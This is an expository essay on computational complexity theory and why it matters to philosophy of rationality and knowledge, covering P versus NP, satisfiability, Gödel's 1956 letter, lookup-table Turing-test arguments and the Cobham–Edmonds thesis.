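# Computational tractability and the theory of rationality and knowledge

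## Computable problems and tractable problems

Computability theory is the study of which problems a mechanical procedure can solve at all. Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve them, and how fast those amounts grow with the size of the problem. Logicians founded computability theory in the 1930s. Complexity theory followed about thirty years later, when computers had become common and their users kept encountering problems that a machine could solve in principle but not in practice.

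Philosophers took up computability quickly and complexity much more slowly. Yet many theories of knowledge and rationality describe a reasoner who believes every logical consequence of her beliefs, or whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability exactly. We have to know how much time and memory such reasoning would take before we can say whether anyone with finite amounts of both could fit the description, and whether it matters if nobody could. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that these demands on time and memory bear on the nature of mathematical knowledge, the problem of induction, economic rationality and many other topics. The argument relies on a few technical notions, most of which need only school mathematics.

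### Problems and machines

In complexity theory, a *problem* is an infinite family of questions, such as "Is x a prime number?" for every x. A single question from that family, such as "Is 91 a prime number?", is called an *instance*, though in ordinary speech we would call it a problem. Solving the problem means having a single method that answers every instance correctly.

Complexity theorists study problems with infinitely many instances, because a program can quickly answer any finite list of questions by looking up the answers in a stored table. For example, either White can force a win at chess from the opening position or it can't, so a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the correct answer, though nobody knows which. Complexity theorists therefore study chess on n by n boards, for every n.

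Alan Turing made "method" precise by describing an imaginary device, now known as a *Turing machine*. It has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. One rule might be "in state 3, on reading a 1, write a 0 and go into state 5." Other rules move the head one square left or right. Given enough time, the device can carry out any calculation that a modern computer can. According to Church's thesis, named after the logician Alonzo Church, Turing machines can compute whatever any mechanical procedure can compute. The thesis is not a theorem, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal notion, but the rival definitions that logicians proposed all turned out to describe the same functions. A problem is *computable* if some Turing machine halts on every instance with the right answer, however long it takes.

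Some problems are not computable. The standard example is the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Running the program answers the question only if it stops. Suppose that some program H always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D loops for ever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". When D is run on its own text, it therefore stops if H's output is that it won't, and runs for ever if H's output is that it will stop. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

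The halting problem becomes computable if we add a time limit ("will the program stop within t steps?"), because we can run the program for t steps and see whether it stops. Computability in this sense is easy to achieve, and it doesn't depend on how large t is.

### Counting steps

Complexity theorists measure a method's running time in elementary steps, as a function of the *input length* n, the number of symbols it takes to write the instance down. For a number, n is the count of its digits, which can be far smaller than the number itself. *Computational Complexity Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a binary numeral of 60 digits can denote a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Counting up to such a number is impractical, even though a method that works through its digits is quick.

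Instances of the same length can differ in difficulty (the smallest prime factor of an even number is obvious, for example). The usual convention is to measure a method by its *worst case*, so its running time t(n) is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of length n. Mole (2025) justifies this convention in *Computational Complexity* on the grounds that a table of ready-made answers can make any chosen handful of instances easy, so we learn little about the problem itself from the easy cases. Mole also notes a drawback for anyone who studies minds, which is that nobody usually knows how often the hard cases occur in life.

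A running time is *polynomial* if some fixed power of n bounds it, up to a constant factor: n, n² and 5n³ + 20 all qualify. It is *exponential* if n stands in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. On a machine that carries out a billion steps a second, the difference looks like this:

| Input length n | n² steps | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
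| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 27 microseconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 60 | 3.6 microseconds | 0.2 milliseconds | 36 years |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

At n = 10, the cubic and exponential methods each take about 1,000 steps. At n = 60, the cubic method takes 216,000 steps and the exponential method more than a billion billion. A machine a thousand times as fast would let the cubic method handle inputs ten times as long in the same time, but it would let the exponential method handle inputs only about ten symbols longer, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

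The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that some Turing machine solves in polynomial time. A problem is *tractable* if a reasoner could actually have the resources to solve it, and membership in P is the usual, though disputable, way to make that precise. Turing machines are slower than ordinary computers, but this doesn't affect which problems are in P, because a Turing machine can simulate t steps of an ordinary computer in roughly t³ steps, and the cube of a polynomial is still a polynomial.

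### Multiplying and factoring

Two problems about the same numbers can differ greatly in difficulty. The school method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps. Two 135-digit numbers therefore take about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a millisecond. Factoring is the reverse operation, recovering the primes from their product. The simplest method, trial division, tests 2, 3, 4 and so on as divisors. The number of tests can grow in proportion to the number being factored, and so exponentially with its number of digits.

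The best published method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, is much faster. Aaronson puts its running time at roughly 2 raised to the cube root of n, omitting constants and smaller factors. That grows more slowly than 2ⁿ but faster than any polynomial. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer used the company's Claude model to help factor a 270-digit number. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), this took coordinated computing capacity but no new algorithm. Nobody has proved that factoring lies outside P. The evidence that it does is a long record of failed attempts to find a fast method, and much of the cryptography on the internet depends on such attempts continuing to fail.

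Other questions about large numbers are easy. Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder, determines whether two numbers share a factor, and it needs at most five divisions for each decimal digit of the smaller one. The AKS test, which Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published in 2004, decides in polynomial time whether a number is prime. It can show that a 400-digit number is composite without finding any of its factors, so a person can learn with relatively little computation that a number is composite and still have no feasible way to factor it.

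### Finding and checking

A proposed factorisation may be hard to find, but it is easy to check by multiplying the factors together. The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check in this way. More exactly, a problem is in NP if some polynomial-time method can confirm every "yes" instance when given a suitable *certificate*, a piece of extra information of polynomial length, and never accepts a certificate for a "no" instance. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial", and the name refers to an imaginary machine that can guess the certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a method that finds the answer unaided can ignore the certificate.

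The central example comes from propositional logic, in which letters stand for statements and "and", "or" and "not" combine them into formulas. The *satisfiability problem*, SAT for short, is this: given a formula, can some assignment of "true" and "false" to its letters (a *valuation*) make the whole formula true? Suppose a host lays down three conditions for a dinner. Anna or Boris comes. If Anna comes, so does Clara. Boris and Clara do not both come. With ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the conditions become

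(A ∨ B) ∧ (¬A ∨ C) ∧ (¬B ∨ ¬C).

If Anna and Clara come and Boris stays at home, every bracket is true, so the formula is satisfiable. That valuation is the certificate, and one pass through the formula is enough to check it. Without being given such a valuation, the truth-table method has to go through the valuations one by one. There are eight for three letters and 2ⁿ for n letters. With 60 letters, at a billion valuations a second, the full table takes the 36 years computed above. SAT is in effect the problem of whether a set of conditions is consistent. It comes up in scheduling conferences, designing circuit boards, and working out whether one's beliefs can all be true together.

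SAT is central because of *reductions*. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If problem X reduces to problem Y, a fast method for Y yields a fast method for X, because one can translate an instance of X into an instance of Y and then apply the method for Y.

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog of that name, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. SAT reduces to this kind of problem, at least for formulas built like the dinner formula, as a row of brackets with "and" between them. Create one imaginary user for each item in each bracket. Make two users friends if they come from different brackets and do not contradict each other, as A and ¬A would.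 The dinner formula gives six users, and three of them are mutual friends: A from the first bracket, C from the second and ¬B from the third. That is the satisfying valuation again. In general, a formula of 300 brackets is satisfiable exactly when the network contains 300 mutual friends, because such a group must take one item from every bracket and can never include both a letter and its negation. (*Computational Complexity Theory* works through the mirror image of this construction, with mutual strangers in place of friends.)

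A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently proved that SAT is NP-complete. For any problem in NP, some machine checks its certificates, and the proof describes that machine's run in propositional letters, with one letter for "square 5 holds a 1 at step 12", another for "the machine is in state 3 at step 12", and so on. The machine stops after polynomially many steps, so polynomially many letters suffice. Further conditions exclude every run that breaks the machine's rules or fails to end in acceptance, while the letters for the certificate stay free. The resulting formula is satisfiable exactly when some certificate would make the machine accept.

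Richard Karp published a list of 21 NP-complete problems in 1972, and *Computational Complexity* now puts the number in the tens of thousands. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Complexity theorists widely believe that no such method exists, and therefore that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

NP-completeness is a property of a whole family of instances, and small changes to the family can remove it. Satisfiability can be solved in polynomial time if no bracket has more than two items, as in the dinner example, but it is NP-complete if brackets can have three. A hard family also need not contain many hard instances. Mole's example is the video game Tetris, where certain questions about optimal play are NP-hard. The proof encodes logic problems as sequences of blocks, and it does not show how hard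 it is to play nearly optimally on the random sequences that players actually meet.

### Validity as the complementary problem

A formula is *valid* if every valuation makes it true, and a conclusion follows from some premises exactly when the formula "if the premises, then the conclusion" is valid. For example, the dinner conditions imply that Boris or Clara comes, because either Boris comes, or Anna comes and brings Clara. Since a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, one can test whether a conclusion follows by adding its negation to the premises and checking whether the result is unsatisfiable.

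When "yes" and "no" are exchanged in this way, the certificate supports the answer "no", because one valuation is enough to show that a formula is not valid. For example, it does not follow that Clara comes, because Boris could come alone. Showing that a formula is valid by truth table requires checking all 2ⁿ rows. A short proof would also serve as a certificate of validity, and many valid formulas have one, but nobody has found a proof system in which every valid formula has a proof of polynomial length.

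The class *coNP* contains the problems whose "no" answers have certificates that a polynomial-time method can check. Validity is *coNP-complete*, meaning that it belongs to coNP and every problem in coNP reduces to it. To reduce a coNP problem to validity, we first swap its "yes" and "no" answers. This gives a problem in NP, which reduces to SAT by the Cook–Levin theorem. We then negate the formula that this reduction produces. The negated formula is valid exactly when the original formula is unsatisfiable, which is exactly when the answer to the coNP problem is "yes".

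For a reasoner who needs answers but not certificates, satisfiability and validity take practically the same amount of computation. A polynomial-time method for either problem can also solve the other in polynomial time, by negating the formula and reversing the output. Therefore, even in propositional logic, a polynomial-time test of whether a conclusion follows from its premises exists if and only if P = NP.

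Whether NP and coNP are the same class is also an open question, and most complexity theorists expect that they differ. Factoring, stated as the yes-or-no problem of whether x has a divisor greater than 1 and no larger than y, belongs to both. Such a divisor certifies a "yes". The full list of x's prime factors, all larger than y, certifies a "no", and the AKS test confirms that they are prime. If an NP-complete problem were also in coNP, the two classes would be equal, so factoring is probably not NP-complete. The case that factoring is hard is therefore weaker than the case that SAT is hard, because a fast factoring method would not, as far as anyone knows, give fast methods for the rest of NP.

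Two larger classes include both NP and coNP. *PSPACE* contains the problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP because a machine can check the possible certificates one at a time, reusing the same memory for each. *EXP* contains the problems that a machine can solve in a number of steps bounded by 2 raised to some polynomial in n. It includes PSPACE, and it is the only one of these classes proved to contain problems outside P.

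## The argument that efficiency matters as well as computability

Every problem in P, NP, PSPACE and EXP is computable, so computability theory puts them all in one category. *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that, by this standard, telling whether White can force a win from a given position in n by n chess is no harder than telling whether two numbers share a factor, even though every known method for the chess problem can require searching exponentially many cases.

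One can accept all of this and still hold that only computability matters to philosophy, a view Aaronson questions. On that view, Turing's proof that no program solves the halting problem revealed something about the limits of reason, whereas the slowness of a particular method is a practical problem that a faster computer may solve. Aaronson grants that the difference between 10 seconds and 20 seconds is a matter for engineers, but he doubts that the same is true of the difference between 10 seconds and a number of seconds written as a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. He compares such differences to the one between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

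### The argument step by step

Aaronson argues mostly by example. The general argument behind the examples has roughly this form:

1. Theories of mind, knowledge and rationality credit reasoners with abilities, such as telling what follows from their beliefs or holding a conversation.
2. A reasoner with finite time and memory can have such an ability only if the cost of exercising it does not grow too fast as the cases get larger.
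3. The gap between polynomial and exponential growth, unlike a twofold difference in speed, survives changes of machine and notation.
4. Therefore the gap can help to explain which abilities reasoners have and which they lack, and a theory that considers only computability misses that explanation.

An ability, in the relevant sense, covers an open-ended range of cases. Someone who can add can do so with numbers she has never seen, and we would hesitate to say she could add if she had only memorised twelve sums. This is why how fast running time grows with problem size matters more than the time any one case takes. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n, a faster reasoner can use it to solve only slightly larger problems, so no plausible improvement in the reasoner turns the method into a general ability.

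It is a mathematical result that any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time by a Turing machine, with one tape or two. Writing numbers in binary instead of decimal doesn't change this either, because it makes them only about 3.3 times as long. Changes like these can erase a twofold difference in speed. The distinction between finite and infinite, however, is too coarse to capture some differences that matter. For example, a quantum computer can compute exactly the same functions as a Turing machine, so computability theory does not distinguish them, yet a quantum computer can factor numbers in polynomial time and no known method for ordinary computers can. Aaronson therefore describes the gap between polynomial and exponential as a "middle ground", because it is unaffected by engineering details but can reflect a change in the physics.

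His example of the gap explaining something comes from biology. Creationists sometimes compare evolution to a tornado that assembles a Boeing 747 as it passes through a junkyard. A tornado could do this in principle, but the expected number of tornadoes grows exponentially with the number of parts. Simulated evolution, by contrast, often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of variables. The comparison fails because of that difference in growth, and a person who asked only what is possible in principle would not see why it fails. (Nobody can yet calculate from first principles whether four billion years was long enough for a human brain to evolve, as Aaronson admits.)

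### Gödel's question about short proofs

In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure to determine whether any given mathematical statement is true. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists, even for the narrower question of whether a statement has a proof. People usually conclude that mathematics cannot be mechanised.

In a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann on 20 March 1956, Kurt Gödel raised a doubt about that conclusion. He asked for von Neumann's opinion on the problem of deciding whether a formula F of first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", has a proof of n symbols. The problem is computable because a machine can write out every string of n symbols and check whether it is a proof of F. But even with only two symbols there are 2ⁿ strings, and for n = 1,000 the universe would decay into black holes and radiation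 long before any computer got through them.

Gödel asked whether a machine could do much better. He wrote ψ(F, n) for the number of steps that a machine needs for F and n, and defined

φ(n) = max ψ(F, n), taken over all formulas F.

This is the worst-case measure that complexity theorists later adopted. He stated that φ(n) must grow at least as fast as k·n, for some constant k, and asked how fast it grows for the best possible machine. If the answer were k·n, or even k·n², a machine could take over all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. The mathematician would pick an n so large that nobody would have any use for a longer proof, and if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the question any more.

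Suppose, for instance, that k is 1 and the growth is n². Searching for a proof of ten million symbols, or several thousand pages, would take 10¹⁴ steps, which is about 28 hours at a billion steps a second. Hilbert's procedure would still not exist, but mathematicians would have little need for it.

Gödel thought it quite possible that φ(n) grows this slowly, because the proof that Hilbert's problem is unsolvable seemed to yield no lower bound better than k·n, and he knew of other finite problems in which a clever method replaces N trials with about log N steps. He wondered whether testing for primes was one of them. The AKS test has since shown that polynomially many steps are enough for primes. Most complexity theorists now think he was wrong about the general question. If the n symbols allowed for the proof count towards the length of the input, his problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time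 method for it exists if and only if P = NP. Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, says the letter can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP question. It did not influence the people who later formulated the question again, because it lay among von Neumann's papers and the editors of Gödel's works learned of it only in 1988.

Gödel's letter shows that Church and Turing's theorem does not settle whether a machine could do the mathematician's yes-or-no work, though most people think it does. The answer depends on how fast φ(n) grows, which the theorem leaves open. Resolving P versus NP would not necessarily settle the question either. A method that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would prove P = NP but be useless, which is presumably why Gödel spoke of n and n². A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that machines must do worse than mathematicians, since there is no good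 evidence that people can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. The theorems that people try to prove may have some special structure that makes them easier than the worst case, but Aaronson lists the nature of that structure as an open question.

### A table that could hold a conversation

In 1950 Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that a machine could, in principle, pass with a dictionary of prepared responses to every possible input.

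Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) works out in detail how a machine could hold a conversation by looking up stored replies. Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed within an hour. A large team of programmers goes through them and keeps those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine looks for strings that begin with A, B, C, and so on. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it gives sensible answers for the whole hour.

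Block wanted to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies. Aaronson uses the same table against people who claim that no computer could ever pass a test of that capacity, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human mathematicians can do something that no computer can. Aaronson allows a generous 10²⁰ bits for any conversation that two people would realistically have. A table that lists every possible conversation up to that length, with the next reply beside each, is finite. The function from conversations to replies is therefore computable, and nothing in computability theory rules out a machine that passes the test.

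The obvious reply is that no such table could exist. Penrose instead replied that a machine might give right answers by chance, without understanding, but Aaronson thinks the obvious reply was the best one open to him. That reply changes the claim from "no computer could do this" to "any computer that did this would need time, memory or program size that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation." The new claim might be true, but nobody knows how to prove it, since nobody can even prove that P ≠ NP. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested a variant to Aaronson, in which a compact program exists but finding it would take exponential resources. A sceptic who makes either claim is making a conjecture in complexity theory. The alternative is to concede that a machine could pass every test but deny that passing is enough for a mind.

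To work out the size of the table, Block started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences per hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings for a one-hour test. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, asked how long a test a table could pass if it filled the universe. Physicists' estimates suggest that the universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits, which Shieber rounded up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. Each further bit of conversation doubles the number of cases, so a table of that size can handle about log₂ 10²⁰⁰ bits, or roughly 670. English carries about one bit per letter, so this is enough for some 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) also takes account of the time that signals need to cross so large a store, and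 in the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) Shieber gave the new limit as a few seconds.

*Passed the Turing Test* (2024) recalls that Turing expected machines with a storage capacity of 10⁹ to play the imitation game well by the end of the twentieth century. By Shieber's measure, a table of 10⁹ bits would cover about thirty letters of conversation. *Passed the Turing Test* argues that machines have passed. If so, they did it without a complete table, and the conjecture that a machine needs astronomical resources is false for conversations as long as those judges have tried.

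In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque moved the argument to a case that is easier to inspect. A person who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. The person looks up each sum in Book A, which has a chapter for each possible first number, a section for each possible second number, and so on for twenty levels, with the sums at the last level. The book has 10²⁰⁰ entries, while the universe has about 10¹⁰⁰ atoms by Levesque's figure. A shorter book would not help, because if it covered only 10²⁰ of the lists, the chance of it containing a random list would be one in 10¹⁸⁰.

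Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits and four short procedures, which amount to adding a column of digits, writing down the last digit of the result and carrying the rest to the next column. Levesque argues that a person who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if she has never heard of addition, while a person who could somehow memorise Book A would only be looking sums up. The claim that one can produce the right sums "in principle" without being able to add relies on Book A, which cannot exist.

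This is a good argument about tables, but a weaker argument that every compact method amounts to understanding. Block describes a machine that replies exactly as you would because it computes the paths of all the particles in your body. Continuing that simulation for another hour means solving the same equations again, with no exponential growth, and Block still thinks the machine would not be intelligent. Aaronson also declines to say that being polynomially bounded could give a program a mind.

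### From Turing's remark to Aaronson's essay

Turing made the essential point about reasoners in 1950, in answer to the objection that a machine can never surprise us. He thought the objection rests on the assumption, which he called useful but false, that when a mind learns a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it." He had no theory of how much work it takes to derive the consequences. The year before, von Neumann had asked how much work one particular procedure takes, Alfred Tarski's method for deciding questions in elementary algebra and geometry. But he asked in a letter, and Urquhart relates that this too was private correspondence.

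Christopher Cherniak brought computational complexity theory into epistemology in 1984 with "Computational Complexity and the Universal Acceptance of Logic". He held that we can predict what a creature will infer only if we know which inferences are easy for it and which are hard, a ranking he called a feasibility ordering. He also used complexity results to question whether rationality requires a complete command of logic. *The Universality of Logic* disputes the idea that the ordering can vary without limit. It defends the view that all rational creatures share some logical abilities, so no correct ordering for any of them could rank those abilities as too difficult.

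Twenty years after Cherniak, Adam Morton applied complexity theory to traits such as caution and persistence in inquiry in *Epistemic virtues, metavirtues, and computational complexity*. He doubted that the full system of complexity classes carries over to human thinking, but held that some results are so general that they must apply to any finite creature.

Aaronson names Cherniak's and Morton's articles as perhaps the closest in spirit to his own 2011 essay. He found only 32 papers under "Computational Complexity" in a large index of philosophy, most of them theorems about particular logics, and he partly blamed complexity theorists for explaining themselves badly. He includes a topic in the essay only if a specific result from complexity theory bears on it; the existence of hard problems is not enough. The essay's account of knowledge and its use of learning theory matter most to epistemology.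 Aaronson claims only that complexity theory adds something to the old problems, not that it dissolves any of them. He expects it to prove more relevant to philosophy than computability theory was, but the argument from abilities doesn't depend on that forecast.

### Differences of degree

A critic may object that the argument exaggerates a difference of degree. On any given input, the polynomial and exponential methods both take finitely many steps, and the exponential method may even be faster on small inputs. It becomes slower once inputs are long enough, but the length at which this happens marks no difference in kind.

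Book B in Levesque's example contains a lookup table, and nobody objects to a table of a hundred sums. A table alone is enough for adding single digits but not for adding twenty ten-digit numbers, so anyone who reliably gets the larger sums right must have a method that exploits the structure of the problem. We can therefore infer something about how a reasoner works from the fact that she copes with long cases. That inference relies on how fast the table would have to grow with the size of the problem.

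Block found a more serious difficulty with amending the definition of intelligence to require that sensible replies come from a process that averts exponential explosion. He asks whether "averts" means avoiding the explosion altogether or postponing it for long enough. If postponement is enough, a variant of his machine may qualify, perhaps one with a smaller vocabulary, fewer duplicated strings and some conversational tricks. If the process must avoid the explosion altogether, human beings may not qualify, because our minds may use methods that would eventually explode but happen to work for conversations of the lengths we encounter.

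This is a strong objection to putting a growth rate into the definition of intelligence, but a weaker one to the claim about abilities. An exponential method becomes impractical at some length, which we have to estimate case by case. A complete table of English conversation reaches that length within a minute. A variant of the table that lasted longer would do so because of its tricks, which is why McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, insists that the table must be exhaustive and not rely on vaguely imagined tricks. For some other exponential method, the limit might lie beyond anything humans will ever need, and then the gap would not explain anything about human abilities.

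### Competence and performance

Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky distinguish competence from performance. They say our competence extends to sentences of any length. Boredom, distraction, limited memory and death prevent us from understanding very long ones, but a theory of language can ignore these limits. A philosopher could similarly say that we are competent to draw every logical consequence of our beliefs, and that lack of time affects only our performance.

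But the number of steps is a property of the method, and a person's competence presumably consists in having some method. Trial division takes exponentially many divisions no matter who carries it out or under what conditions. If we ignore that number, anyone who can divide is competent to factor every integer, and anyone who can fill in a truth table is competent to decide every question of propositional logic. Competence could then no longer explain why people with pencil and paper can multiply large numbers but not factor them.

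The linguist's idealisation is informative because a speaker with a compact grammar could follow somewhat longer sentences if they had somewhat more memory, whereas more memory would hardly help a speaker who relied on a table. Block makes a related point against the claim that we, unlike his machine, could converse for ever under ideal conditions. Describing those conditions requires separating the mechanisms of language from those of memory, attention and motivation, and whether they are separate is a hypothesis about how the mind works.

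Morton adds that limited resources differ from an interfering emotion. We need courage because we are subject to fear, but in principle one could write down what a courageous person would do, and a person without fear could follow the instructions. Following instructions for managing limited memory or time, however, uses up memory and time. In his example, a teacher can recite her students' names but forgets some of them in class. As each conversation begins, she tries to work out whether the names will come this time, and the effort makes her forget names she would otherwise have remembered. Morton calls this the metaresource catch. Because of it, we cannot in general describe the best reasoning first and add the limits afterwards if we want advice that a limited reasoner can use. Whether an ideal has to offer such advice is a separate question, and Cherniak's argument about norms depends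 on the answer.

### Where cost does not matter

Aaronson limits the argument's scope. He writes that complexity theory tends to help when we want to know whether some fact helps explain anything, but not when we ask only whether one fact determines another, however long the chain of inference between them. For example, the output of a Turing machine that halts after 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is just as definite as that of one that halts after ten.

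For the same reason, the size of Block's table doesn't undermine his argument. He was attacking a definition, and a single possible case of something that meets the definition without being intelligent refutes it, even if the universe is too small to contain that case. Shieber concedes this. The size matters only when we ask what actual machines and people can do, or what we can infer from their doing it.

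Aaronson discusses an argument, due to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that shows how questions about computability and efficiency differ. A waterfall passes through a vast number of physical states. By labelling those states suitably, we can match them to the steps of any computation, including one that plays chess. If the existence of such a labelling is enough, the waterfall seems to compute chess moves as much as any computer does. But to use the waterfall to choose a move, Aaronson notes, somebody would have to translate the position on the board into a state of the water and then translate the resulting state back into a move. He conjectures that a program that did this translating could play equally well, in about the same time and memory, without the waterfall.

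Theories of knowledge and rationality contain some claims about what given facts determine and others about what a person knows or can rationally doubt. A set of axioms that entails a theorem does so however long the shortest proof is. But the length of the proof and the difficulty of finding it are relevant to whether a person who knows the axioms also knows the theorem, or is irrational to doubt it.

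## Whether polynomial time captures what a finite reasoner can do

Before we can say that a theorem is too hard for someone to find, we need a standard for "too hard". Complexity theorists mostly use the *Cobham–Edmonds thesis*, which says that the problems a reasoner could feasibly solve are exactly those in P. Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds each proposed a version of it in the mid-1960s. Like Church's thesis, the thesis equates an informal notion with a precise one, so we can't prove it and can only ask how well the two match.

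The thesis is that every problem in P is feasible and that every feasible problem is in P. The argument about abilities depends mostly on the second claim, because its premise is that a problem lies outside P and its conclusion is that nobody has a general ability to solve it.

### The case for the thesis

Edmonds came to the polynomial-time standard through the problem of dividing a group into compatible pairs when some people can't work together. There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to pair off forty people, and checking a billion a second would take ten million years. Edmonds found a method that needs on the order of n⁴ steps for n people, or about 2.6 million for forty. He wrote in 1965 that, for practical purposes, the difference between polynomial and exponential growth often matters more than the difference between finite and infinite.

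He has mostly turned out to be right. When someone finds a polynomial-time method for a problem people already cared about, the exponent is usually small or soon reduced. The AKS test for primes at first took roughly n¹² steps, and Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance brought that down to about n⁶.

Stricter standards than polynomial time tend to depend on the machine. A Turing machine with two tapes can check whether a string of length n reads the same backwards in about n steps, by copying the string and reading the copy in the opposite direction. A machine with one tape has to move back and forth, and provably needs about n² steps. So whether a problem can be solved in linear time depends on the machine, but whether it is in P does not, as long as we leave out quantum computers. This makes P useful to philosophers, who rarely want to commit to a view about the brain's hardware.

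Feasible tasks should also combine. If someone can feasibly turn a contract into a list of conditions, and can feasibly check such a list, then she can feasibly check the contract. Polynomial time has this property. A method that takes n² steps produces at most n² symbols, so a second method that takes m³ steps on an input of length m needs at most n⁶ steps to process them. Cobham made this closure under composition part of the definition of his class, as Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). A fixed limit of n² steps would not be closed under composition.

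According to *Computational Complexity Theory*, the hallmark of a feasible problem is that anyone who can pose it can also solve it. For example, anyone who can write down two numbers can plausibly also carry out Euclid's algorithm on them. But a person can write down a number of a few hundred digits and be unable to factor it.

### Huge exponents and tiny bases

A method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps on an input of n symbols is polynomial, but it takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with more than three thousand digits, on an input of two symbols. For an exponential method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps, the formula gives only about 1.01 at a million symbols. The exponential method takes fewer steps than the polynomial one until inputs are about thirty trillion symbols long.

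Closure under composition makes very large exponents unavoidable. Suppose we run ten methods in a row, each taking time quadratic in the length of its own input and each working on the output of the one before. The last can take n¹⁰²⁴ steps, where n is the length of the first input. Anyone who counts n² as feasible and holds that feasible tasks always combine must therefore count n¹⁰²⁴ as feasible too. We could draw the line at n³ instead, but then feasible tasks would not always combine, and which tasks count as feasible would depend on the machine.

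The usual reply, that natural problems rarely have such running times, is right about huge exponents, but bases well below 2 are common. For *3-SAT*, the satisfiability problem for formulas with at most three items in each bracket, the best proved bound in the early 2020s was about 1.31ⁿ, where n is the number of letters. At a billion steps a second, this comes to a hundredth of a second for 60 letters, compared with 36 years for the truth table. It comes to about nine minutes for 100 letters and nine million years for 200. A smaller base therefore lets the method handle only somewhat longer formulas before it becomes useless.

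A much stranger example came in October 2026, when AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found a method for 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than 2 to the power of any fixed fraction of n. The exponent in OpenAI's bound is n·log log n/√(log n), up to a constant factor. If we set that constant to 1 and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent at 65,536 letters is exactly n, so the bound is no better than the truth table's. The exponent falls to half of n only at 2²⁵⁶ letters, or about 10⁷⁷.

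Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the version of the algorithm that attains the main bound searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits into any computer's memory. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm in a whole family of related ones gains anything for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, whatever constants one chooses.

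The Cobham–Edmonds thesis is therefore false as an exact equivalence. It holds as a generalisation about the problems people actually meet, with exceptions on both sides. The argument about abilities still works if anyone who uses it checks the actual running time and not only the complexity class.

### Chess on an ordinary board

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that every problem in EXP reduces to n by n chess. Since P ≠ EXP, no polynomial-time method can determine the winner from an arbitrary position on an n by n board. But people play on a board of 64 squares, which has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A program could in principle mark the checkmates and work backwards until every position had a label. Because the board's size is fixed, this program runs in constant time in the standard terminology, as does a program that adds 2 and 2. Yet at a billion positions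 a second, it would need more than 10²⁸ years to finish.

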